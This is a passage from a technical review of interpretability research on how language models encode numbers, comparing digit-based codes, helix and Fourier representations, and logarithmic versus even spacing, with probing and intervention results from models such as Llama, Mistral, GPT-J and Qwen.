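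The results for other bases are better evidence that models encode digits. In base 9, for example, 52 is written as 57 (five nines plus seven). A base-9 circle is about as easy to read as a base-10 circle, yet the base-9 probes recovered only 7 per cent of the numbers in Llama and 8 per cent in Mistral. If the models encoded only exact values, base 10 should have no advantage. The base-5 probes did fairly well, at 67 and 72 per cent, probably because the last digit in base 5 depends only on the last decimal digit.

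The probes can recover digits from numbers written as words, so the digits they find are not simply copies of characters. Levy and Geva applied the Llama probes to the words "zero" to "fifty" without further training, and the probes were right 68.6 per cent of the time at the best layer. These words contain no digits, although a word like "twenty-two" names the tens and the units separately.

Levy and Geva suggest that models learn to represent numbers digit by digit because this makes them more resistant to noise. If a model represented 120 as a point on a scale of value, an error of 1 per cent could turn it into 121, but an error of that size is too small to turn one digit into another.

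Researchers tested whether Llama uses the digits by giving it prompts such as "375 + 0 =" and changing its hidden state at layer 3. They moved one digit to the opposite side of the circle on which the model represents it, which should turn 375 into 325. The model gave the exact intended answer in 10 to 15 per cent of cases, depending on the digit, and came close in about half. Moving the hidden state along a straight direction of value gave the intended answer less than 1 per cent of the time. The digits evidently affect the output, but the researchers had to magnify the change 19-fold. They justify this by supposing that the model may also hold the number in other forms.

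Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, also found evidence that a model encodes the answers to sums as digits. They read hidden states at the equals sign of three-digit additions in Gemma 2 2B. Near the end of the network, circular probes and probes that treated the ten digits as unrelated categories both recovered the answer's first digit more than 90 per cent of the time. A linear probe did poorly at every layer. Since larger sums have larger first digits, it should have done reasonably well if the hidden states had followed value along a straight line. However, Gemma writes numbers one digit at a time, so these hidden states may reflect the digit it is about to write more than the sum.

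### A mixture of spelling and magnitude

Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, a paper that Cacioli cites under Veselovsky's name, measured spelling and value together. They asked six language models to rate the similarity of every pair of numbers from 0 to 999 on a scale from 0 to 1. They then predicted the ratings from edit distance and from a logarithmic distance,

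d(x, y) = 1 − exp(−|log x − log y|).

For a smaller number S and a larger number L, this equals 1 − S/L, apart from a tiny constant that allows for zero, so it depends only on the ratio of the two numbers. It is 0.005 for 199 and 200, and 0.89 for 100 and 900.

In two further versions of the question, they wrote the numbers as int(52) or str(52), which programmers use to mark something as an integer or as a string of characters. The share of variation in the ratings that each distance explained, averaged over the six models, was:

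| Numbers written as | Logarithmic distance alone | Edit distance alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| plain numerals | 61% | 21% | 73% |
| integers | 65% | 16% | 72% |
| strings | 41% | 31% | 62% |

Adding edit distance to logarithmic distance explains another 12 percentage points for numerals with no declared type, 8 for those declared as integers and 21 for those declared as strings. Declaring the type therefore changes how much each distance contributes, but both still contribute. Even for strings, logarithmic distance explains more than edit distance does.

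These ratings are responses to a vague question, and 100 and 900 are similar in that they differ by only one digit. Marjieh and colleagues also trained linear probes on Llama-3.1-8b to predict logarithmic distance and edit distance from the hidden state at the end of the question. On a large set of pairs, the predictions correlated with the true values at 0.92 for logarithmic distance and 0.65 for edit distance. But at that point the model is about to give its rating, which depends on both distances, so the hidden state should contain both regardless of how the vectors for the two numbers are arranged.

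The researchers also tested whether similar spelling leads models to make wrong decisions. In one example, a model needs a compound at 785 parts per million and must choose the closer of two test tubes, at 685 and 791. The wrong choice, 685, differs from 785 in one digit, while the right one, 791, differs in two. Llama-3.1-8b chose wrongly in 37 per cent of such cases, Llama-3.1-70b in 11 per cent and GPT-4o in 0.02 per cent. With five-digit numbers, the error rates rose to 47, 19 and 0.4 per cent.

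The similarity ratings predicted these decisions poorly. Edit distance alone explained 36 per cent of the variation in GPT-4o's ratings but only 11 per cent in Llama-3.1-70b's, although Llama made far more mistakes. GPT-4o can evidently rate two numerals as similar because of their spelling without confusing their values.

Correct choices don't show that a model used value, either. Marjieh and colleagues designed the options so that the right one always shared the target's first digit and the wrong one never did, so a model that only matched first digits would score perfectly.

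### Digits with a continuous carry

*The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) suggests from longer additions that digits and magnitude can be parts of the same representation. The study gave Qwen3-4B, which writes one digit at a time, 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. It examined the hidden states in the last layer just before the model wrote a digit in the middle of the answer. The states formed ten groups, one around each digit's output vector, which the model uses to score that digit as the next token. Within each group, the states split by whether the column had received a carry of 0, 1 or 2.

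Wen and colleagues also found that hidden states for the same column total shifted gradually as the contribution from the lower columns grew, and approached the group for the next digit as that contribution neared the next whole number. In 123 + 392 + 136, for example, the tens column adds up to 14 and the units column to 11, so they contribute 14/10 + 11/100 = 1.51 to the hundreds column. The carry is the whole part, 1. The hundreds column itself adds up to 5, so the hundreds digit is 5 + 1 = 6.

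Most mistakes occurred near those boundaries. The researchers modelled them by assuming that Qwen reads the contribution with random noise, with an estimated standard deviation of 0.05. A contribution of 1.98 would then be read as 2 or more about 34 per cent of the time, while 1.51 would almost never be misread. This noise model explained 80 per cent of the variation in error rates. In one set of states, pushing the hidden state towards a higher or lower carry changed the digit Qwen preferred, and states near a boundary needed a smaller push.

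Wrong carries could also explain answers that are off by multiples of 10 or 100. In Levy and Geva's example, 132 + 238 + 324 + 139, the units add up to 23. Carrying 1 instead of 2 gives 823 rather than the correct 833, but a carry that is off by one cannot give 633. The explanation also comes from work on a model that writes digits separately. Llama 3 writes the whole total as one token, and nobody has shown that its mistakes come from wrong carries.

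If the same pattern holds for small sums, it would sometimes place neighbouring values together despite their different digits. In 15 + 24 = 39 and 15 + 25 = 40, the tens digits add up to 3 and the units contribute 0.9 and 1.0, so the hidden states before the first digit of the answer should lie close together, near the boundary between 3 and 4. The sum 10 + 30 also equals 40, but its state should lie elsewhere because its tens digits add up to 4 and there is no carry. The distance between states would therefore depend on how the total is reached as well as on the total itself.

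*Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) shows that averaging hidden states can hide a carry that the network uses. In a small transformer trained on multiplication, replacing hidden states with those from a matched example with a different carry changed the next digit as predicted in 85 to 95 per cent of cases. Replacing them with the average of an unmatched group worked in only about 10 per cent, because the average mixed the carry with other differences in the column.

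### What tokenisation changes

According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), early Llama models and the Qwen family use one token per digit, while newer Llama models and OpenAI's recent open models have a single token for each number of up to three digits. With one token per digit, the hidden states for 52 and 62 may be similar only because both numerals end in the same token. If each number has its own token, the model has to learn that 52 and 62 share a digit. Levy and Geva's result for Llama 3 is therefore more informative than their almost identical result for Mistral.

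Using only single-token numbers doesn't rule out the digit account, because a model can still learn which digits a token represents. Cacioli found that the logarithmic arrangement in Llama-3 hardly changed when the analysis used only single-token numbers. This rules out an effect of splitting numerals into several tokens, but the arrangement could still reflect digits the model has learned.

In a longer numeral, a token may not contribute the value it has on its own. A tokenizer that groups digits in threes from the left splits 1234 into 123 and 4, so the token 123 contributes 1,230. The vector at that position could reasonably reflect either 123 or 1,230.

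Fu, Zhou and colleagues (*Convergent Evolution*, 2026) show that tokenisation can determine what a network learns from the same operation. They trained transformers from scratch on addition, with a separate token for each number from 0 to 999. In one version, the numbers had up to nine digits, split into up to three tokens. The last token of the answer is then the sum of the two numbers' last tokens with any thousands dropped, so 700 and 600 give 300. After this training, a linear probe could read a number's last digit from its embedding almost perfectly.

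In the other version, the two numbers and their sum always fit in a single token each. Probes for the last digit stayed near chance, and the embeddings differed between training runs. Learning to add in pieces therefore produces a digit code, but learning to add is not enough by itself.

Models can also learn about digits from ordinary text. When Fu and colleagues trained a transformer on web pages, their probe for the last digit scored 85 on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. The score fell to 29 when they replaced the numbers in each text with those from another. Models that read each number as a single token can evidently learn last digits partly from how people use numbers, perhaps because round numbers appear in different contexts from others.

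### Number pairs that separate the accounts

One comparison keeps the numerical difference fixed and varies the shared digits. The numbers 41 and 49 are 8 apart, as are 47 and 55, but only the first pair shares a digit. On an evenly spaced scale, the two distances would be equal, and on a logarithmic scale, 47 and 55 would be slightly closer together than 41 and 49. If the vectors encode digits, 47 and 55 should be further apart than 41 and 49.

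People show digit effects too. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) cites experiments in which reaction times jumped where the tens digit changes, and others in which people processed tens and units separately. For example, people compare 42 and 57 faster than 47 and 62, because the larger number in the first pair also has the larger units digit. A jump between 49 and 50 in a network is therefore evidence that it encodes digits, but doesn't rule out that it also encodes value on a scale.

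A code that keeps the digits in order is harder to distinguish from value. Suppose a network represents hundreds, tens and units on three separate axes, so that 199 is at (100, 90, 9) and 200 is at (200, 0, 0). These points are about 135 apart, while 100 and 200 are only 100 apart. On a line of values, 199 and 200 would be 1 apart. A linear probe can't detect the difference, because adding the three coordinates gives the exact value of every number.

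Cacioli's 26 values can't settle this either. They do count against edit distance alone, which is 1 between any two of the numbers 20, 30, and so on up to 90, and so can't put them in order. But except for 15 and 150, every value on the list is a single non-zero digit, with or without zeros after it. Its first digit and length determine its value, so a network that recorded only these, with the digits ordered from 1 to 9, could produce much the same logarithmic arrangement. Testing pairs such as 199 and 200 would show whether the network is doing this.

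## The case that numbers lie on circles and helices

A network can record a number's last digit without splitting the number into digits. If it arranges the numbers around a circle that repeats every ten steps, 7, 17 and 27 fall on the same point, and 8 lies one step further round. Levy and Geva's probes also used circles, but with a separate one for each digit place. On the helix view, the network places the whole number on several circles at once, each repeating after a different number of steps, and often also represents the number's size along a straight direction. The idea comes from small networks trained only on modular addition, where sums wrap round like the hours on a clock.

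### Coordinates and rotation

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, describe a number n by the coordinates

n, cos(2πn/T₁), sin(2πn/T₁), …, cos(2πn/Tₖ), sin(2πn/Tₖ),

where T₁ to Tₖ are the periods of k circles. A matrix converts these coordinates into a hidden state, and so determines how large each circle is and which way it faces. If there is only one circle, the linear coordinate n stretches it into a corkscrew, which is an ordinary helix. If there are several, they all share the same linear direction, and Kantamneni and Tegmark call the result a generalised helix.

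On a circle with period T, the number n lies at an angle of 360n/T degrees. To add two numbers, a network can add their angles, which means rotating the point for one number by the angle of the other. For 27 + 15, leaving out full turns, this gives:

| Period | Angle of 27 | Angle of 15 | Sum of the angles | Numbers at that angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | 180° | 0° | even numbers |
| 5 | 144° | 0° | 144° | numbers ending in 2 or 7 |
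| 10 | 252° | 180° | 72° | numbers ending in 2 |
| 100 | 97.2° | 54° | 151.2° | 42, 142, 242 and so on |

For answers below 100, the circle with period 100 would be enough if the network could read it exactly. But neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart on it, so a small error would turn 42 into 41 or 43. On the circle with period 2, both wrong answers lie on the opposite side from 42. The circle with period 100 gives the approximate size of the answer, and the circles with shorter periods make it exact.

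The coordinates of the sum follow from those of the two numbers. If their angles are α and β, then

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β,

and a similar rule gives the sine. The network therefore has to multiply coordinates, whereas on a straight line it would only have to add them.

Rotation weakens the argument that learning to add produces an evenly spaced line. That argument assumed that the network adds numbers by adding their vectors. If the network instead adds by rotating, 3 + 4 and 2 + 5 still end at the same point, so equal sums can match without the numbers lying on a line. Rotations preserve distances, so 27 is as far from 28 as 57 is from 58, but the distance between two numbers need not grow with their numerical difference.

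### Why 27 can lie closer to 37 than to 28

On a circle of radius 1, two numbers that differ by d have a squared distance of

2 − 2cos(2πd/T).

If the circles and the linear direction are all at right angles to one another, their squared distances add up. A linear term of 0.1 per unit contributes (0.1d)². With circles of periods 2, 5 and 10, the squared distances are:

| Numerical difference | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Linear term | Total |
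|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 1.38 | 0.38 | 0.01 | 5.77 |
| 2 | 0.00 | 3.62 | 1.38 | 0.04 | 5.04 |
| 3 | 4.00 | 3.62 | 2.62 | 0.09 | 10.33 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 1.38 | 3.62 | 0.16 | 5.16 |
| 5 | 4.00 | 0.00 | 4.00 | 0.25 | 8.25 |
| 10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The squared distance from 27 is about 5.8 to 28, 5.0 to 29, 4.0 to 47 and 1.0 to 37, so 37 and 47 are both closer to 27 than 28 is. Similarly, 52 lies much closer to 62 than to 49, as it would if the network encoded digits. These distances contradict the claim about nearness, but the claim about order holds because the network still represents magnitude with a linear coordinate that puts all the numbers in sequence.

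A correlation over a wide range of numbers would hide this failure. Between 0 and 99, the three circles add at most 10.2 to a squared distance, while the linear term can add as much as 98. The squared distances would correlate with the squared numerical differences at about 0.99, even though the nearest neighbours of 27 would be 17 and 37.

Strengthening the linear term restores nearness in stages. At 0.25 per unit, 27 becomes closer to 28 than to 37, with squared distances of 5.8 and 6.3. But numbers 4 apart are still closer than numbers 3 apart, and this reverses only at about 0.87 per unit. Numbers 10 apart are then 8.7 units apart along the line, more than four times the diameter of each circle. A large circle with a long period has a similar effect. Without any linear term, a period-100 circle about four times as large as the other three would also put 27 closer to 28 than to 37. Whether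 a helix preserves nearness therefore depends on the relative sizes of its circles and linear term.

### The helix in three language models

Kantamneni and Tegmark looked for such a helix in three language models with 6 to 8 billion parameters: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They tested the models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J solved 80.5 per cent, Pythia-6.9B 77.2 per cent and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0 per cent.

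To choose the periods, they applied a Fourier transform to GPT-J's hidden states for the numbers 0 to 360. The transform measures how strongly a series repeats at each period, and it showed peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10. The peak at 2 disappeared when they added the number 361, so they treat these results as preliminary. They also included a period of 100, partly because people write numbers in base 10.

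They then fitted the helix to the hidden states and tested whether the models use it. In a sum such as 31 + 15, they replaced the hidden state at 31 with the fitted helix point for 27 and measured how much the model's score for 42 rose. Inserting the actual hidden state for 27 shows how large the effect can be. For comparison, they repeated the test with circles alone, with a ninth-degree polynomial, and with the nine main directions of variation. The increases in GPT-J's score, at the best layer for each method, were:

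| Task | Actual hidden state | Helix | Circles only | Polynomial | Nine main directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.83 | 3.09 | 6.13 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 2.93 | 6.16 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 4.85 | 4.84 | 6.65 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 4.25 | 4.55 | 5.24 |

The polynomial is the most useful comparison for testing whether numbers lie on a line. It can fit any gently curving line, whether the numbers on it are evenly spaced or compressed, but it can't fit a pattern that repeats every few numbers. For addition, the polynomial achieves 37 per cent of the full effect and the helix 86 per cent, so a smooth number line leaves out much of what GPT-J uses to add. For division by 5, where the approximate size of a number matters more, the polynomial does as well as the helix.

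Removing the linear term lowers addition performance by only 0.38 points, but this understates the importance of magnitude because the circles-only version still includes the circle with period 100, which the numbers from 0 to 99 go around only once. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that one of this circle's two directions overlaps with the linear direction, so the circle can partly replace the linear term.

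Two controls make it unlikely that the helix fits only because it is flexible. When the researchers fitted it to 80 per cent of the numbers, the points it predicted for the other 20 per cent still worked better than the main directions of variation. When they shuffled the numbers before fitting, the helix had no useful effect. But the helix probably doesn't capture everything the model represents about numbers, since the nine main directions did better on three of the six tasks.

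### Distances and errors in GPT-J

The measured distances in GPT-J show both parts of the helix. A pattern repeats every ten numbers, but the vectors also move further apart as the numerical difference grows from 0 to 99, although more and more slowly. For numbers from 0 to 9, the distance grows roughly in proportion to the difference. Three equally large circles wouldn't produce these distances. In GPT-J, circles with longer periods tend to be larger, which helps place numerically close numbers near each other. The example with equal circles therefore exaggerates the problem, though these results don't settle whether 27 lies closer to 28 or to 37 in GPT-J.

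GPT-J's mistakes also fit a helix. Of its wrong numerical answers, 45.7 per cent were 10 too low and 27.9 per cent were 10 too high. Numbers 10 apart fall on the same points on the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10, so a network that reads the answer from a helix should confuse them easily. Kantamneni and Tegmark also considered whether GPT-J had failed to carry. If so, answers 10 too low should have been more common when the last digits added up to 10 or more, but they weren't. The errors of 10 and 100 that Levy and Geva found in Llama could therefore come from circles as well as from separate digits.

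Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that GPT-J uses circles because a straight line would have to be extremely precise. They fitted a line to GPT-J's vectors for 0 to 99 with an R² of 0.997, where 1 is a perfect fit, and then added numbers along it. For answers up to 100, this method was right less than 20 per cent of the time, while GPT-J itself was right more than 80 per cent of the time. Even with such a close fit, the value read from the line for each number is typically off by about 1.6. The errors of two numbers combine to about 2.2, so their sum rounds to the right answer less than a fifth of the time.

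They also traced the calculation through GPT-J's 28 layers. Attention heads, which copy information between positions, bring the helices for the two numbers to the end of the prompt, mostly in layers 9 to 14. The MLPs, the parts of each layer that transform the vector at a single position, build the helix for the sum in layers 14 to 18 and turn it into an answer in layers 19 to 27. But the researchers couldn't find the step that multiplies the coordinates, so the model's use of the trigonometric rule remains a conjecture. The helix for the sum fitted less well in Llama, which may use other methods too.

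### Why a periodic pattern may be unreadable

A network's embeddings can have the right periods without encoding remainders in a usable way. Fu and colleagues applied a Fourier transform to the number embeddings of many systems and found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in all of them. The systems included transformers, other language models such as Mamba, and the word embeddings GloVe and FastText. The peaks appeared even when they represented each number only by how often it occurs in a text collection, probably because writers prefer round numbers, so frequency jumps at every multiple of ten.

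They then tested whether a linear probe could tell from a number's embedding what remainder it leaves when divided by 2, 5 or 10. Their transformer scored 96 out of 100 for division by 2 and 85 for division by 10, where the remainder is the last digit. An LSTM, an older type of recurrent network, scored close to chance after training on the same text, although its peak at period 10 was larger than the transformer's.

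A peak requires only that the average embedding differ from one last digit to another. A probe also needs the individual numbers with different last digits to lie apart. Fu and colleagues prove that the first doesn't guarantee the second by placing numbers on a single line at

A × (last digit) + B × (number of complete tens).

Suppose A is 5 and the numbers run from 0 to 999. If B is 0.03, all the numbers ending in 3 lie between 15 and 18, and all those ending in 4 lie between 20 and 23, so a linear probe can separate the ten groups perfectly. If B is 100, then 27 lies at 235, 28 at 240 and 37 at 335. The average positions for the last digits are still 5 apart, so the peak at period 10 is just as high. But numbers ending in 7 are now scattered along the entire line, and a linear probe can assign each last digit only one continuous stretch of it. Its accuracy is therefore at most 10.9 per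 cent, compared with 10 per cent for guessing.

When B is 100, the numbers are in perfect order, but their variation in size makes their last digits unreadable because size and last digit lie along the same direction. If the last digit had its own direction, a probe could ignore size. Whether a probe can read a remainder therefore depends on how much the embeddings vary for other reasons along the directions that encode it. In the LSTM, this other variation overwhelmed the periodic signal.

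Fu and colleagues trained models under controlled conditions to find out what makes remainders readable:

- The training text matters because numbers need informative contexts. When each number could interact only with surrounding words and never with another number, the score for last digits fell from 85 to 45. With up to eight numbers in each stretch of text, it was 77. When the researchers replaced every number with a random one, keeping only the overall frequencies, it fell to chance, but the peaks remained.
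- The architecture also matters. Adding residual connections, which carry each layer's input past the layer unchanged, raised the LSTM's score from chance to 85 for division by 2 and 39 for division by 10.
- The optimiser, the rule that adjusts the network during training, has a smaller effect that depends on the architecture. A newer optimiser called Muon gave the transformer a score of 85 for last digits, compared with 72 for the more common AdamW, but slightly lowered the score of Mamba-2.
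- The tokenizer can decide the outcome too, as it did in the networks trained only on addition.

The derivation from word co-occurrence can also account for periodic embeddings. If numbers that differ by 10, 20 or 30 occur together more often than numbers at nearby differences, this pattern strengthens the wave with period 10.

Base 10 also influences the periods. Fu and colleagues trained networks on six-digit addition in other bases. In base 15, probes could read the remainders after division by 3, 5 and 15, but in base 16 they did no better than chance. The researchers' explanation is that adding last digits splits into two smaller problems when the base is the product of two smaller factors with no common divisor, as with 10 (2 × 5) and 15 (3 × 5) but not 16. The explanation is tentative, but the results imply that periods 2, 5 and 10 reflect how people write numbers, since the quantities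 are the same in every base.

Larger models aren't limited to these periods. In DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, probes scored 84 for the remainder after division by 7 and 92 after division by 9. In smaller models such as GPT-2, probes for both remainders scored at chance. So a few circles tied to base 10 probably don't fully describe how the largest models represent numbers.

### Similar waves in different models

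If the periods come from text and notation, separately trained models should arrange numbers similarly. Štefánik and colleagues used RSA to compare the distances between number embeddings across eight models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families. In every pair of models, these distances agreed better for numbers than for 1,000 randomly chosen pieces of words, although some of the Phi models matched the others less closely.

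They also ranked the frequencies in each model's embeddings by strength, and all eight models had the same top 63. The agreement is perfect partly because the researchers chose 63 as the largest cutoff at which all the models agreed. But with about 500 possible frequencies, eight models would hardly ever share the same top 63 by chance, and the random word pieces showed no such agreement.

Štefánik and colleagues call the representations "broadly interchangeable", which is stronger than these comparisons justify. Because RSA can't detect rotations, a vector taken from one model could still be meaningless in another. The claim has better support within a single model. A probe trained on one layer of Llama 3.2 1B usually worked on the other layers, except the first and last.

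This probe represents every number from 0 to 999 as a combination of waves, whose frequencies it learns. The waves also determine the pattern for numbers it wasn't trained on, so it can recognise 437 even if that number wasn't in its training data. In most of the cases tested, it identified the exact value of such numbers in ordinary sentences more than 90 per cent of the time. Levy and Geva's whole-value probe therefore failed more because it used a single large circle than because models don't encode whole values.

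In a separate experiment, the researchers moved hidden states towards the wave pattern for the right answer when a model had made a mistake. With the best settings they found, this corrected up to 30 per cent of multiplication errors and up to 42 per cent of division errors, which is evidence that the waves influence the answers.

### Adding months in base 10

The months also lie on a circle in language models. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama 3.1 8B works out which month comes six months after August by treating August as 8, adding 6 to get 14, and then converting 14 to February. It does not rotate August halfway round the circle, although a model could get the answer that way.

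The researchers located the sum in Llama's hidden state with an optimisation method that searches for a few directions whose contents determine the answer. They then copied the contents of these directions from questions about months into ordinary addition prompts. If Llama had already calculated the month, copying from the question about August should have made February more likely. Instead, it made 14 more likely. Across all the questions, Llama gave the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, more than 60 per cent of the time, and never gave a month. Sums of 9 and 21 produced different numbers, although both correspond to September.

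Probes also couldn't reliably find the circle of months in layer 18, where Llama combines the two inputs at the end of the prompt and would have needed it. They could reliably find it at that position only from layers 22 to 25. Probes trained on ordinary addition did find circles in layer 18, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, in questions about months, weekdays and hours.

Feucht and colleagues traced much of the calculation to 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2 per cent of the neurons in that layer's MLP. Switching them off reduced Llama's accuracy in addition from 95 to 24 per cent, while switching off all the other neurons in the MLP reduced it only to 86 per cent. The 28 neurons fall into groups, each of which responds periodically to the sum and writes to the circle with the same period. When the researchers switched off just the two neurons for odd and even sums, probability moved from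 the correct month to the months next to it. The circle with period 2 evidently helps Llama distinguish neighbouring answers by separating consecutive numbers, so distance on that circle does not match numerical distance.

The researchers could also change the answer by rotating the points on these circles, using probes trained only on addition. For the question about four months after March, changing the sum from 7 to 6 should change the answer from July to June. The changes mostly had the intended effect, but only when the circles were ten times their natural size. *Algorithms in a real LLM*, a report on a personal website, describes an independent repetition that gave the predicted answer 55 per cent of the time for weekdays and 65 per cent for months. This supports the result, but the need for such large circles suggests that other information in the hidden state also affects the answer.

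These results cover only one model and only forward addition. Llama was also much worse at converting sums to months than at calculating them. It answered every question about months correctly when the sum was 12 or less, but only 55 per cent when the sum wrapped round to the next year. Many of its wrong answers came from calculating the right sum and then converting it to the wrong month.

### How much of a number line remains

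Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of neural networks, presents the same findings for a general audience in *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*. It describes language models as placing each number on several circles, and rejects the idea that they have an "internal ruler" with numbers along a straight line. For example, 17 is at position 1 on a circle of period 2, at 2 on a circle of period 5, at 7 on a circle of period 10, and at 17 on a circle of period 100.

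The last of these circles is something like a bent ruler, because for any two numbers up to 50 apart, a larger difference means a larger distance on it. For the months, weekdays and most of the hours that Feucht and colleagues studied, the relevant sums fall within this range. Goodfire notes that such large circles are imprecise and suggests that the smaller ones make up for this. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024) describes a similar arrangement, in which slow waves approximate the size of the answer and fast waves determine properties such as whether it is even.

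A circle of period 100 differs from a line in the distance between 0 and 99, which are neighbours on the circle but the two farthest points on a line from 0 to 99. In GPT-J, distances keep growing up to 99, which supports a linear term. In Llama, the copied sums are evidence against one. Llama sometimes answered 114 instead of 14, which circles explain because the two numbers share a point on every circle whose period divides 100. A linear term in the copied directions should have separated them.

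The results for Llama don't rule out a linear term elsewhere in the hidden state, because the copied directions contain only what the model needs for small sums. Feucht and colleagues also think they missed some neurons with long periods, since using only the 28 neurons caused errors mainly when both numbers were large. Circles with short periods are easier to find than a line or a circle with a very long period, because they repeat many times within the range tested.

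On the helix view, a network can still put numbers in order, through a linear term or a circle with a long period, but this order need not determine the distances between whole vectors. How strongly the order affects those distances in a given model depends on the sizes of the circles, which a good helix fit alone doesn't establish.

A helix and a digit code also imply different distances between consecutive numbers when the tens digit changes. On a helix, 49 is as far from 50 as from 48, because distance depends only on the numerical difference. In a digit code with equally large circles for the tens and units digits, the squared distance from 49 to 50 would be twice that from 48 to 49, because both digits change. GPT-J does show a break of this kind at 100, where its main direction of variation jumps, so Kantamneni and Tegmark restricted their helix to numbers below 100.

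## Whether the spacing is even or compressed

A linear term or a large circle can put numbers in order, but the order doesn't determine how the gap between 1 and 2 compares with the gap between 91 and 92. The two gaps are equal on an evenly spaced scale, while on a logarithmic scale the first is about 63 times as long as the second. Researchers have reported both kinds of spacing in language models, sometimes in the same models, and much of the disagreement comes from differences in their methods.

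### Probes that read the logarithm

Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024), in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, gave 9,000 addition questions about numbers with 2 to 10 digits to two Llama 2 models and Mistral 7B. Despite the title, they then trained linear probes to predict log₂ x from the models' hidden states, rather than the number x itself. They chose the logarithm because a fit to raw values between 10 and almost 10 billion would be unstable.

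If a probe predicts log₂ x perfectly, its outputs for 100, 1,000 and 10,000 are equally spaced. So the experiment found, if anything, logarithmic spacing along the probe's direction, and the word "linearly" refers only to the probe.

The predictions correlated highly with the targets at every layer, but a high correlation is easy to achieve over such a wide range. The nine lengths were equally common, so a probe that used only the number of digits would reach an R² of about 0.99. In the first layer of Llama 2 7B, the predictions tended to depend on length alone. By layer 10 they were much closer to the actual numbers. Probes for a random number of the same length that wasn't in the question did worse, so the hidden states contain information about more than length.

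Zhu and colleagues also found that, at every layer, fewer than half of the predictions came within 1 per cent of the right number. This is a strict test, because 1 per cent is about a two-thousandth of the logarithmic range. Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network didn't help, so they conclude that the encoding is linear or nearly so. But they didn't train any probe to predict x itself, so they never compared even spacing with logarithmic spacing.

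### Steps that shrink as the numbers grow

In *Number Representations in LLMs*, AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025) measured the spacing directly. They used groups of numbers around powers of ten, such as 1 to 20, 81 to 120 and 981 to 1,020. Each prompt gave three examples of a number equalling itself, then the test number and an equals sign. They read the hidden state at the final equals sign, where the model is about to repeat the number.

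Two methods reduced the hidden states to positions along one direction. One was PCA, which ignores the numbers' values. The other was partial least squares (PLS), which uses those values to look for a direction along which position rises and falls with the number.

To describe the spacing, they averaged the positions in each group and calculated how much longer each tenfold step is than the one before. On an even scale, the step from 100 to 1,000 is ten times as long as the step from 10 to 100, so this scaling index is 10. On a logarithmic scale all tenfold steps are equal and the index is 1. Below 1, the scale is even more compressed than a logarithm. The results, each from the layer where the method fitted best, were:

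| Model | Order (PCA) | Scaling index (PCA) | Order (PLS) | Scaling index (PLS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 2.62 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.78 | 4.65 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.96 | 1.15 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.96 | 1.05 | 0.88 | 14.87 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.41 | 1.14 | 0.93 | 2.00 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.93 | 1.33 | 0.91 | 1.93 |

With PCA, every model's scale is close to logarithmic or more compressed. Higher values such as 1.33 are still far from the 10 that linear spacing would give, although AlQuabeh and colleagues describe them as approaching linear. With PLS, the scales look less compressed, and Mistral's looks stretched, though its index varied widely between runs (a standard deviation of 8.28).

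The researchers attribute the difference to PLS being fitted to the numbers themselves. The largest numbers therefore dominate the fit, which favours directions that spread them out. A probe trained on the logarithm has the opposite bias. Neither method can establish how a model spaces its numbers, because each partly reproduces the spacing of its training target. PCA is the fairer test, although it covers only one direction, which accounted for 31 to 60 per cent of the variation.

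The high correlations for order are weaker evidence than they seem. A model that put five groups of numbers in the right order but arranged the numbers within each group at random would still have a rank correlation of 0.96. Most of the results could therefore come from models recognising roughly how long a number is.

The compression may have little to do with numerical value, at least in Pythia, because random letters produce almost the same result. AlQuabeh and colleagues replaced the numbers with letter sequences that took up as many tokens, and ordered these mainly by length. Pythia's scaling index was 0.53 for letters and 0.54 for numbers. The rank correlation for letters was 0.89 in both Pythia and Mistral, and in Llama 3.1 8B it was higher for letters (0.56) than for numbers (0.41). In all six models, however, the main direction accounted for more of the variation between numbers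 than between letter sequences, so numbers lie closer to a line.

They also applied PLS to questions about birth years and populations. For birth years, Llama 3.1 8B had a rank correlation of 0.84 and a scaling index of 0.50, which they take as a sign of strong compression. The index means something different here, because they divided the answers into four equally sized groups instead of using powers of ten. If each group held a quarter of the people, and most were born recently, the groups' average birth years would lie closer and closer together. A perfectly even scale would then also have an index below 1. For populations, the rank correlation was too low for the index to mean much.

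### Distances between whole vectors

Cacioli measured distances between whole centroids, which required neither choosing a direction nor using a target. A matrix of logarithmic differences fitted these distances better than a matrix of plain differences at all 16 of the later layers in both Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. At the layers where Llama's arrangement was clearest, the rank correlation was 0.93 to 0.96 for logarithmic differences and 0.51 to 0.69 for plain ones. A logarithmic formula explained 83 to 88 per cent of the variation in the distances, while a formula that assumed even spacing explained 14 to 32 per cent.

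Bending an evenly spaced number line can't by itself explain Llama's result. On a bent line like the one derived from word co-occurrence, the distances between far-apart numbers level off, so a logarithmic formula may fit them better than a straight line does. But the distances would still rank in the same order as on an even scale, and the rank correlations show that Llama's don't.

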